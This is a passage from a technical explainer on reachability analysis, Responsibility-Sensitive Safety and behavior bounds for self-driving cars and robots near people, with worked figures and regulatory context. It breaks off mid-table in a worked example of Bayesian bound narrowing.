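### Forward and backward reachable sets

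Another approach is to calculate everywhere the person could be, called the *forward reachable set*, and keep the robot out of it. Someone who walks at up to 2 meters per second could be anywhere in a disc of radius 6 meters around their starting point after 3 seconds. That disc covers about 113 square meters, which is larger than most rooms. A robot that must avoid every such disc for the next 3 seconds will often find no path and freeze.

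The plan has to work for every direction the person might take, as though the robot would never observe which one they took. The *backward reachable set*, by contrast, accounts for the robot's ability to react. The computer starts from the failure states and works back to every state from which the person could force a failure. With the same walker, a robot moving at 1.5 meters a second only has to treat gaps of 1.375 meters or less as unsafe.

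Much of this difference comes from how far ahead the robot plans. If it only has to check the half second it needs for braking, the person's disc has a radius of one meter, and adding the robot's stopping distance of 0.375 meters gives 1.375 meters again. The two methods give the same distance here because full braking is the robot's best response to anything the person does. They differ when the best response depends on what the person does, as when a car could swerve to either side of another. A car that fixes its fallback in advance must then keep more distance than one that can wait to see which way the other goes.

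### Two cars swapping lanes

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of a full-sized self-driving car whose controller used a backward reachable set. The car and a human-driven car started side by side and had to swap lanes within a short distance, as drivers do where traffic joins and leaves a highway. This is hard for a cautious controller because a car sometimes has to nudge toward its neighbor to show what it intends.

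A planner used a forecast of the human driver to choose a path about three times a second. A lower-level controller followed that path, updating the steering and drive force 100 times a second. Leung and colleagues left both in place and added a constraint from the value function. Their margin was the distance between the two cars, so $V$ was in meters. Whenever it fell to 0.05 or less, the controller could choose only from

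$$\Big\{ u : \; \min_{d \in D} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,d) \ge 0 \Big\}$$

The safe controls are those that keep $V$ from falling even if the other driver does the worst thing possible. There are often many of them, and the controller picked one that kept the car close to its planned path. Earlier filters had switched to the single best evasive action without taking the planned path into account.

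Leung and colleagues bounded the person's behavior by giving the human-driven car the same limits on power, steering and tire friction as the robot car. If the human-driven car could go faster, it could eventually catch the robot car from any distance, so no starting state would be safe forever. They call the equal limits a strong assumption and suggest computing safety over a limited time when it doesn't hold.

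For safety, the first trials on the test track used the real robot car and a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick, at about 8 meters a second. The person sometimes swerved blindly into the robot's path. In simulations based on those runs, the path-following controller alone did not react. A controller that switched to the best evasive action swerved far out of its lane, while the constrained controller swerved and braked much less. Across the trials, the constrained controller was almost as safe as the switching controller, as measured by the value function, and subjected passengers to less force. It also worked in some early runs against a one-tenth-scale car that the robot tracked with laser scanners. A simulated controller that predicted the other car would keep its current speed and heading crashed when that car curved toward it.

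The robot car avoided collisions in the experiments, but the guarantee failed. $V$ dropped below zero, which should be impossible if the model is right. In one run it fell from about 0.5 to −0.3 in a few tenths of a second, so the other driver could have forced an overlap of about 30 centimeters. The error was in the model of the robot car, not in the bound on the other driver. The calculation assumed that the robot car could turn its front wheels instantly, but a full sweep takes about two seconds.

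The model was too conservative because it assumed the other car could change its turning radius instantly. The robot therefore sometimes swerved away from a car that was staying in its lane but slightly off-center. Starting evasive action early enough to help with the steering problem would have required a threshold above 0.5 meters, which would have prevented lane swaps even with a careful driver.

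Two other shortcuts weakened the guarantee. The controller could violate the safety constraint, with a penalty, when it found no other solution. After some swerves took the car off the road, Leung and colleagues added a separate constraint for a roadside wall. But a car that can avoid another car by swerving right, and a wall by steering left, may not be able to avoid both. Proving that it can would require a single calculation that includes both the other car and the wall.

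### What happens to the grid as the state grows

Leung and colleagues knew how to correct the steering model, but each correction adds a variable to the state. A standard solver stores $V$ on a grid, and a grid with $N$ points along each of $n$ dimensions has $N^n$ points. Their model had seven dimensions, so even with just 9 to 13 points along each, the grid had about ten million points, and computing $V$ took roughly 70 hours on an eight-core processor.

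If each point took the same time to compute, adding an eighth dimension with nine points would lengthen the computation to 26 days, and doubling the number of points along each of the seven dimensions would lengthen it to more than a year. Each extra pedestrian also adds at least two dimensions. The car could react 100 times a second because it only had to look up the stored answer, but an answer that takes days to compute can't be updated quickly when the road or the bound changes.

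Faster hardware helps with small problems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a grid solver for graphics processors that recomputes the unsafe set while the robot moves. On one workstation card, it solves a standard two-vehicle chase problem 112 times a second, using a three-dimensional grid with 51 points along each dimension. That is fast enough to update the unsafe set whenever the robot discovers an obstacle, or to shrink the person's control set as the robot observes the person.

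In four dimensions, the method computes 61 solutions a second with 31 points along each dimension, but only 4.5 with 51 points. Weekly and Bayen say that computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and that they "only move the constants". They recommend other methods above four dimensions.

Solving on a grid preserves the formal guarantee better than any of the approximations below, because the computed set approaches the true one as the grid gets finer. But a robot uses one particular grid, so some error remains. On the four-dimensional chase, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set was at first more than 7% smaller than an established solver's, because the two programs treated the edge of the grid differently and used different amounts of numerical smoothing. Once those settings matched, the results agreed to within 0.6%. An engineer who wants a proof needs a bound on the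 numerical error, or at least a safety margin larger than that error.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can store an approximate value function $V$ without a grid. One way to train it is to measure how badly it violates the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation at many sample states and adjust it to reduce the error. This method needs accurate slopes of $V$, which are hard to learn where $V$ has sharp corners.

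Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, avoid using gradients. In many systems the best control is always at one of its limits, such as full braking. Their program therefore tries each control at its upper and lower limits and keeps whichever leads to the better next state, according to the current network. It trains in short windows of time, starting from the end of the encounter and working backward, and freezes each window before moving to the earlier one.

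They tested the method on problems with up to 80 dimensions, far more than grid-based methods can handle. On the 80-dimensional problem, which had a known answer, the network labeled about 2% of the unsafe states as safe. That is impressive accuracy for a problem of this size, but it does not prove safety. Their filter also kept a small physical race car from hitting the track boundary for ten laps, while the same car without the filter crashed three times on its first lap.

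To get some guarantee back, Feng and colleagues test the network statistically. They sample starting states that it labels safe, simulate what happens, and look for a subset in which at most 1% of states lead to failure, with a chance of at most one in ten billion that the test is misleading. If no simulation fails, the number $N$ of samples has to satisfy

$$(1-0.01)^N \le 10^{-10}$$

or about 2,300 samples. On a 13-dimensional problem, flying a quadrotor through a gate, the network labeled 3.73% of all states safe, and the test confirmed a subset covering 3.65%. The other 96% includes many states from which no controller could have succeeded.

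This guarantee is weaker when a person is involved, because it limits the share of bad states among states chosen at random, and an adversarial person can steer toward the bad ones. The simulations also can't cover everything the other side might do.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, address the second problem. Their network predicts the region from which a wheeled robot can retreat to safety around newly discovered obstacles. For each sampled starting state, they calculate the farthest that any allowed disturbance could push the robot off course and require that much extra clearance. The guarantee is still probabilistic over starting states, but for each state that passes, it covers every allowed disturbance.

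The disturbances are small, about two centimeters a second in each direction plus a slow turn, and the extra clearance grows to roughly half a meter over eight seconds. If the disturbance were a person walking at 1 meter a second, the clearance would have to grow to eight meters in that time. The approach would then have the same weakness as planning with forward reachable sets, because the clearance is calculated as if the robot never corrects its course.

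An engineer can also use a logic solver to prove a limit on the network's error over all states. This can restore a true guarantee for the computed set, but Muenprasitivej and Aksaray note that the controller derived from the network remains unproven.

### Training against a simulated adversary

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, can train both sides of the game. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trains one network to control the robot, another, the adversary, to choose the worst disturbances, and a third to estimate the value function. The controller improves by playing against the adversary, which learns to exploit the controller's weaknesses.

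This training tests a controller only against the adversaries it encounters. If the adversary network never found the most dangerous move, the robot may have no defense against it. When Feng and colleagues ran ISAACS on their quadrotor problem, it labeled about 68% of states safe, but its controller succeeded from none of the states they sampled. They were testing a competitor's method on a difficult problem, but someone relying on those estimates would have had no warning that the controller would fail.

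*MAGICS* (2024), a successor to ISAACS, proves that its training converges locally, meaning that it reaches a solution if it starts close enough to one. This makes training more dependable but doesn't guarantee that the resulting robot is safe, because the adversary in a local solution may have missed a better attack.

The guarantee in ISAACS comes from a separate check while the robot is running. As Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac explain in a poster on the method, the robot first simulates taking a proposed action and then following the learned controller as a fallback. It then calculates a forward reachable set around that path, which covers every disturbance within the bound, and checks the set for collisions. If the check passes, the robot can take the action. Otherwise, it can keep to the fallback it checked a moment before.

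A badly trained controller makes the robot conservative, because few of its fallbacks pass the check, but it doesn't make an unsafe action pass. The formal guarantee still holds as long as the forward sets contain everything that could happen. For a larger robot, the most practical arrangement is often to have a neural network propose how to escape and a simpler calculation, which an engineer can prove correct, decide whether to rely on it.

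### Searching for a plan while the robot moves

In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Christie and Losey search only for a good plan from the current state, rather than computing a value function for all states. The robot's cost $J$ combines progress on its task with distance from the person. The robot picks a sequence of actions to keep $J$ low, and an imagined person then picks the sequence that raises it most. The robot thus plans as if it had to commit first, but it replans at every step.

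The method first solves a simplified game with linear motion and quadratic costs, which standard equations can do quickly, and then improves the solution with random changes. An inner loop alters the person's actions and keeps any change that raises the cost. If a change lowers the cost, the loop keeps it with probability $e^{\beta \Delta J}$, where $\Delta J$ is the (negative) change in cost and $\beta$ is a setting. This helps the search escape plans for the person that have a higher cost than similar plans but not the highest overall. An outer loop adjusts the robot's actions in the same way to lower the cost.

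The method has no formal guarantee in practice. Given unlimited time, the search would settle on increasingly good answers, but Christie and Losey say that a finite search may not find the optimal plan. If the inner loop misses the person's most dangerous response, the robot's plan will look safer than it is. Even the optimal plan only minimizes the worst-case cost, and that worst case could still include a collision. The method's advantage is speed. It produced plans in real time for a simulated pair of robot arms with 26 state variables, while an exact solution took more than an hour for a much simpler driving task.

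Christie and Losey also let the designer restrict the imagined person to paths close to a forecast:

$$\lVert \hat{\xi} - \xi \rVert^2 \le \lambda$$

Here $\hat{\xi}$ is the predicted sequence of the person's actions, $\xi$ is the one under consideration, and $\lambda$ sets how far they may differ. A large $\lambda$ gives a wide behavior bound, and $\lambda = 0$ means trusting the forecast completely. In simulation, raising $\lambda$ led to fewer collisions and slower progress. But the bound moves with the forecast, so the person's real behavior can fall outside it if the forecast is bad. Across all pairings of three models of the person with three kinds of actual behavior, the average number of collisions, counted as approaches within five units of distance, was above zero.

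They then tested the method with 24 people, who walked around a room collecting Lego bricks for a tower while a small drone circled it. Each person spent five minutes with the new method and five with an existing one that relies on the simplified game alone. The new method led to significantly fewer approaches within half a meter, which counted as collisions. The drone completed at least as many circuits with the new method, so it hadn't become safer by keeping out of the way. Participants also rated it as safer and more attentive.

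This is good evidence that planning for bad responses helps around ordinary people, even when the search for those responses is imperfect. But the participants were building towers, and none of them was looking for the movement the search had missed.

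## Limiting the assumptions to reasonable behavior in traffic

A self-driving car in the middle lane of a busy highway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot avoid a crash if the driver on the left swerves into it. Reachability analysis that treats other drivers as adversaries would therefore rule out most highway driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) uses this example to argue that a car that must never be in a crash would have to stay in the parking lot. Its alternative, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules meant to guarantee that a car never *causes* a crash.

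They wanted a proof because test driving would take too long. By their figures, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours on the road. To show that a self-driving car has only one per billion hours, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

### Rules that assign blame

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The law doesn't specify what counts as reasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that human drivers decide this by making assumptions about how badly others will behave, since nobody could drive while allowing for the true worst case. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of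 way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Two cars are in a *dangerous situation* when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The *proper response* depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if one drifts too close to the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last and the drifting driver has to stop moving sideways. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so if one gets too close to the car ahead, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last and the driver behind has to brake. If the cars collide, whoever failed to make the proper response is to blame.

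This narrows the behavior bound to conduct that the rules permit. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes similar work by other researchers, who calculate everywhere other drivers could go but leave out moves for which those drivers alone would be to blame.

RSS also covers some behavior outside the bound. If another driver does not respond properly, the car must take evasive action when it can do so without breaking the rules toward anyone else. The car plans this action by assuming that the other driver will carry on as before. Because that assumption is a forecast, the evasive action is not guaranteed to work.

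An engineer can use the rules as a safety filter that substitutes the proper response for the ordinary planner's action. In the design that *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyzes, the ordinary planner takes over again once the distance exceeds the safe minimum by some margin.

### How far to stay behind the car ahead

The formula for the following distance compares where two cars would stop. If the front car is moving at speed $v_f$ and its driver brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$, it travels at least $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$ before it stops.

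The rear car is moving at $v_r$. During a response time $\rho$ it may still be speeding up, at a rate of at most $a$, so it covers up to $v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of up to $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and needs at most another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/(2b_{\min})$ to stop. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

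The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. Only $b_{\max}$ is an assumption about how another person will behave. The other three parameters describe the rear car, which its maker can test.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front car works by induction. The cars cannot collide while the gap is safe, because colliding cars have no gap between them. When the gap shrinks to $d_{\min}$, the rear car still has just enough room to stop behind the front car, whatever the front driver does within the bound. The rear car then makes the proper response until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe. In both cases it has not hit the front car, and the same argument applies from there.

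Under RSS, a car calculates its proper response to each neighboring car separately and obeys the strictest limit. Ten neighbors require ten short calculations, whereas a grid-based value function would need extra dimensions for each one. Treating neighbors separately works only because the rules never conflict. If drivers also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car might have to speed up and brake at the same time.

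The rear-end guarantee requires only that the driver ahead stay within the braking limit and not reverse, but the guarantee for a multi-lane road requires every driver to follow the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the resulting crash-free traffic "utopia". *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) treats that level of compliance as unrealistic but still uses the rules to decide who was responsible for a simulated crash.

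### One assumption decides how many cars fit on the road

Two cars are traveling at 30 meters per second (108 kilometers per hour), one behind the other. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. It needs at most 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 = 135.4 meters to stop. If the front driver brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the front car travels at least 56.3 meters before stopping, so the required gap is 79.1 meters.

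Only the assumption about the front driver varies in the table. The last column shows how many cars can pass a point in one lane each hour if every car is five meters long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front driver | Required gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 22.9 m | 0.8 | 3,870 |
| 8 m/s² | 79.1 m | 2.6 | 1,280 |
| No limit (the car stops dead) | 135.4 m | 4.5 | 770 |

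The widest bound reduces the lane's capacity to a fifth of what the narrowest allows. Many drivers learn to stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which is 60 meters at this speed. For a car with the same reactions and brakes as the one in the example, that gap is safe only if the driver in front brakes at no more than about 6 meters per second squared. People who follow the two-second rule therefore also rely on a behavior bound, usually implicitly.

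The narrowest bound in the table is false on a dry road, where most cars can brake about twice as hard as the bound allows. If the rear car follows at 22.9 meters and the front driver brakes at 8 meters per second squared, the cars can collide at a relative speed of 14 meters per second, about 50 kilometers per hour.

Better brakes on the rear car can make up for a wide bound on the front driver's braking. If the rear car can guarantee braking at 8 meters per second squared instead of 4, the gap it needs behind a front driver who brakes at up to 8 falls from 79.1 to 19.1 meters. An engineer who wants a shorter gap should try this first, because it doesn't require anyone else to behave better.

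RSS makes much stronger assumptions about pedestrians. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, someone standing in a residential street may accelerate at 2 meters per second squared for half a second but is then assumed to slow down at the same rate, which carries them 50 centimeters. A car moving at 10 meters per second that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 meters per second squared takes three seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian who never notices the car and keeps walking at the 1 meter per second they reached in the first half second would cover 2.75 meters.

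In another example, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk, and can drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not to blame under RSS, even though the pedestrian may be killed.

### Slopes, ice and unequal brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study funded by Mobileye's parent company, Intel, tested the formula against physics and found that it misses some collisions when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars travel at 30 meters a second, but now the rear car brakes at 8 meters per second squared and the front car at no more than 4. The rear car would stop so much sooner that the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the rear car has not yet started braking when the front car begins to slow,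 so they would collide unless they started at least 1.9 meters apart. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. Koopman and colleagues added a term that checks the gap when the two speeds are equal.

The parameters themselves are harder to fix. On a downhill road at angle $\theta$, with friction coefficient $\mu$ between tires and surface, a car can brake at no more than

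$$g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, a slope of 10% brings this to zero, so the car can't slow down at all. Turning also uses up friction that would otherwise be available for braking. Brakes fade when they overheat and weaken when they are wet or worn. The front car may even stop on a cleared strip of road while the car behind it, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

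Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap for a range of conditions, with both cars traveling at 25 meters a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or better and the front car at no more than 1 g, the gap is 40.5 meters. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, while the front car's braking has no upper limit, the gap is 727.2 meters. The shortest gap they calculated is 1.4 meters. A car that used one worst case for all conditions would leave a gap of more than 700 meters even on a dry road.

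They therefore divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry pavement or a hill with ice patches. Each region has its own limits and proof, and the remaining doubt is whether the car has chosen the right region. They reject putting probabilities into the distance formula because the result would no longer be a proof.

Dividing up the conditions helps most with facts that a car can observe, such as ice, and less with the braking limit of the car ahead. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, but some drivers fit better tires or brakes, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. Manufacturers could make the assumption true by limiting how hard cars can brake, but drivers would then take longer to stop for other hazards.

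### Which assumptions the standard requires

A published standard could settle what drivers may assume about each other. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, issued one in 2022 called IEEE 2846. For each of several common situations, it specifies which properties of other people's movement a developer must assume a limit on. An overview, IEEE (2022), includes these examples:

| Situation | Limits the developer must assume |
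|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | How hard they brake |
| Driving next to someone | Their sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time |
| Driving with someone behind | How hard they accelerate, how weakly they brake, and their response time |
| A pedestrian crossing the road | Their speed, how quickly they turn, and their response time |

The standard uses symbols for the limits and leaves developers to choose the values. IEEE found only two precedents in regulation at the time. A German rule let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 meters per second squared, which in the example above would mean a gap of 90.4 meters. A UN rule for lane-keeping systems classed braking above 5 meters per second squared as an emergency maneuver, but this limit applied to the automated car's own braking.

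Developers must choose values that cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition has no cutoff, such as the 1 in 100,000 a year that British planners use. A company that records enough driving can measure a rate for almost anything people are able to do, so the definition, read literally, would widen the bound as the company collected more data. Pedestrian top speeds in the studies that IEEE reviewed range widely, from 1.8 meters a second for walking to 4.6 for jaywalking at an intersection and 12.4 for running.

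IEEE's later *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (IEEE 3321-2024) describes how to choose values that suit the situation, update them as the situation changes, and validate the choice. Amendment 2846a-2025 adds merging lanes, lane changes and more kinds of road user to the original standard. The working group published the amendment in May 2026, according to a status report (IEEE, 2026).

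Complying with these documents does not guarantee that a car is safe. The standard does not cover errors in perceiving or predicting other road users, according to the IEEE working group's page, *WG*. A car whose developer assumed correct limits on a cyclist's movement could still hit a cyclist whom its cameras missed.

### Taking the limits from recorded traffic

Developers can look for the missing numbers in recordings of real traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) uses almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For each situation, it takes the most extreme recorded value as the limit.

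In 4,416 cases of a car passing a pedestrian, no pedestrian moved sideways toward the car at more than 0.22 meters a second. For oncoming vehicles, the limit was 0.31 meters a second, based on 2,832 cases. For cyclists it was zero, but that was based on only 73 cases, and a single cyclist wobbling toward the car would exceed it.

Even the pedestrian limit is less secure than the number of cases suggests. It is only a recorded maximum, and there is a 50% chance that someone will exceed it within the next 4,416 similar encounters. It also applies only to people whose path is not expected to cross the car's. Different limits apply to a pedestrian who steps off the sidewalk, so relying on the 0.22 figure requires already knowing that the person will not step off.

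Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, used recorded driving to learn how drivers share the work of avoiding each other, instead of assuming limits on their movement. Their controller uses a control barrier function that leaves part of this work to the other driver, with a share that depends on the scene. This avoids the overcautious driving that worst-case assumptions produce. But the learned share reflects what drivers usually do, so the car loses its safety guarantee when another driver does less than their share.

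### The competent and careful driver

Vehicle regulators have mostly set a standard for the automated car and left its maker to choose the assumptions about other people. A draft UN regulation from January 2026 requires automated driving systems to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June, with support from the European Union, China, Japan and the United States, among others (UN News, 2026).

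One version, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals under a 1958 agreement. It is not yet in force. Those countries have six months to object under a notification dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. China has written its own rules, which take effect in July 2027 and require manufacturers to match the safety of human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United States is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

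GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a proposal for the UN's guidance that treats the careful driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and may compare their car with a model of a human driver or with a description of good driving. The proposal does not rank one approach above the other. In session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the drafting group's chairs explained that the UN rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety argument and monitoring after cars are on the road.

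Comparison with a careful driver can still show that a behavior bound is too narrow. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a street lined with parked cars. If every driver assumed that a child was about to run out from behind each parked car, traffic would stop. But when a ball rolls into the road, a careful driver expects a child to follow and slows down. A car whose proof assumes that no child will appear could keep going and stay within its bound, but it would fall well below the standard of a careful driver.

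### Where the risk goes

Critics can fairly object that a proof limited to "reasonable" behavior leaves out the risk from any behavior its definition excludes. A developer can prove a car safe by assuming that drivers ahead brake gently. The proof then doesn't cover crashes that follow harder braking, and under RSS someone else may also be at fault for them. Physics doesn't determine what counts as reasonable, either. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the RSS rules into a logic of obligations and permissions, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a matter of what a particular society accepts.

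The usual reply is that road traffic already depends on such expectations. IEEE (2023), a white paper, argues that human drivers learn from daily experience what to expect of others, and that automated cars will have to make similar assumptions. This is correct, and the boxed-in car on the highway shows why developers need some bound, but the argument isn't enough to decide whether they should assume braking of 6 or 10 meters per second squared.

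An error in the bound also matters more for a fleet than for one person. Human drivers misjudge each other in different ways, and someone who has had a near miss may leave more room the next day. If a company programs 10,000 cars with the same limit on how hard the car ahead will brake, and that limit is too low, all of them follow too closely until someone changes the software.

The objection is therefore strongest when the developer chooses the number privately. IEEE 2846 allows this. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, and government agencies attend only occasionally as observers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. That is the better arrangement, because a regulator can see from the formula how much a wider limit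 would reduce road capacity and can defend the choice in public. Investigators can check a braking limit of 8 meters per second squared, for example, against recordings of crashes and ordinary traffic. If many drivers brake harder than that, the regulator should raise the limit, even if every one of those drivers was at fault.

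## Adjusting the bound as a person is observed

A bound that applies to every driver has to allow for the most erratic one. A robot that has watched a particular person for a few seconds may be able to use a tighter bound. It can start from what a body or a car is physically capable of and narrow the bound as it observes the person.

Observing a person gives better grounds for widening a bound than for narrowing it. If someone sprints, the robot's assumed limit of one meter a second was too low, but someone who has stood still for a minute may still sprint in the next second. To narrow a bound, an engineer therefore has to assume some connection between a person's past and future behavior, and the guarantee can be no more reliable than that assumption.

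### Fitting the limits to recorded driving

An engineer can assume that future drivers will resemble recorded ones. Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, take $N$ recorded trajectories $x_i$ that begin at the same point and look for the smallest region $\Delta$ that contains a chosen share $\alpha$ of them:

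$$\min_{\Delta} \; \text{area}(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in \Delta\} \ge \alpha$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the whole trajectory stays inside the region and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 1$, the region covers every recorded trajectory. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the program may discard a tenth of them, and it drops the ones that enlarge the region most. *Data-driven reachability analysis for human-in-the-loop systems* (2017) instead fits limits on the driver's controls and computes the region from those limits. In its lane-changing example, the region reached an accuracy of over 85%.

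Driggs-Campbell and colleagues had ten people make 1,000 lane changes in a simulator, then checked the regions against separate validation data. The last two columns compare each region with a generic one for a car at the same speed.

| Share of recorded trajectories kept | New lane keeping inside the region | New lane changes inside the region | Area saved, lane keeping | Area saved, lane changes |
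|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 84% | 64% | 11% |
| 90% | 72% | 68% | 72% | 43% |
| 80% | 63% | 66% | 79% | 51% |

An engineer who asked for 90% coverage would have got about 70%, probably because the program searches for the smallest region that fits one particular sample and so fits that sample too closely. Even when the program kept every recorded trajectory, 16% of new lane changes left the region, and that region was barely smaller than the generic one.

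Driggs-Campbell and colleagues report that the program drops trajectories with extreme steering first and favors those that slow down. This choice is also worrying because a nearby car may most need protection from drivers who swerve or keep their speed. The study measured how well the regions predicted driving but did not use them to control a car, so it has no collision rate to compare with that of the full worst case.

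A fitted region also applies only to the situation in the recordings. Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, points out that limits learned from vehicles approaching at one angle do not suit another angle. Shih tested an alternative with eight people. It predicts actions from the relative position of the two vehicles and produces nested regions that capture the person's path with probabilities from 0.75 to 1. A planner can then choose a smaller region, but only by accepting a lower probability that it contains the person's path.

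### Dropping unlikely actions

A robot can also narrow the bound with a model of the person in front of it. Suppose it knows that people in a room usually walk to one of two doors. It starts with a belief about which door this person wants and updates that belief by Bayes' rule as the person moves. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, turn such a belief into a behavior bound with a threshold $\delta$:

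$$U(z) = \{\, u : P(u \mid z) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $z$ combines the person's position with the robot's current belief. The bound includes every action $u$ that is likely enough, and all of those count equally from then on. The method then computes everywhere the person could go, with the belief as an extra part of the state. This is necessary because each step the person might take would also change the belief, and so change which steps the bound allows next. The belief $P$ changes at the rate

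$$\dot{P} = \gamma\,(P_{+} - P) + k(P)$$

where $P_{+}$ is the belief after a Bayesian update on the latest movement, $\gamma$ is how often the robot observes the person, and $k$ allows for people changing their minds.

Treating all the likely actions equally protects against some errors in the model. In one test, the person walked to a point midway between the two goals in the model. A standard Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the path straight ahead, and the robot collided with the person. With the threshold, the bound still included that path, and the robot kept clear. Bansal and colleagues repeated the scenario with a small wheeled robot and a real participant. The bound was smaller than the full worst-case region. These were demonstrations, without collision rates over many runs.

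The guarantee requires the robot's belief to assign a probability of at least $\delta$ to every action whose true probability is at least $\delta$. The region then contains every place the person can reach through such actions. Even with a perfect model, the guarantee does not cover actions whose true probability is below $\delta$.

The same mathematics shows how long a robot must observe a person before it can justify narrowing its bound. In another example, the person either walks nearly straight or moves at random, and the robot begins with only a 10% belief in straight walking. That belief takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to reach 90%, and takes longest when the person keeps walking 15 degrees off the straight line. Bansal and colleagues suggest guarding against both kinds of behavior until 11.2 seconds have passed. If the robot instead narrowed its bound as soon as its belief reached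 90%, a hostile person could fool it by walking perfectly straight for 3.2 seconds and then turning suddenly.

### What happens when the person takes the dropped action

The robot in the earlier example moves at 1.5 meters a second, brakes at 3 meters per second squared, and has a safety filter that checks four times a second. A person ahead can stand still, walk toward it at 1 meter a second or run toward it at 2. The robot's model gives these actions probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The robot also allows for the model being wrong, in which case each action has a probability of one third. It starts with even odds that the model is right or wrong, and drops any action whose overall probability is below 5%.

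Each check multiplies the odds in favor of the model by 0.90 ÷ (1/3) = 2.7 if the person has stood still and by 0.01 ÷ (1/3) = 0.03 if the person has run.

| Time | What the person just did | Gap | Belief in the model | Probability of running | Speed limit assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | | 2.75 m | 50% | 17% | 2 m/s |
| 0.25 s | Stood still | 2.375 m | 73% | 9.7% | 2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | Stood still | 2 m | 88% | 4.9% | 1 m/s |
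| 0.75 s | Stood still | 1.625 m | 95% | 2.6% | 1 m/s |
| 1 s | Ran | 0.75 m | 37% | 21% | 2 m/s |

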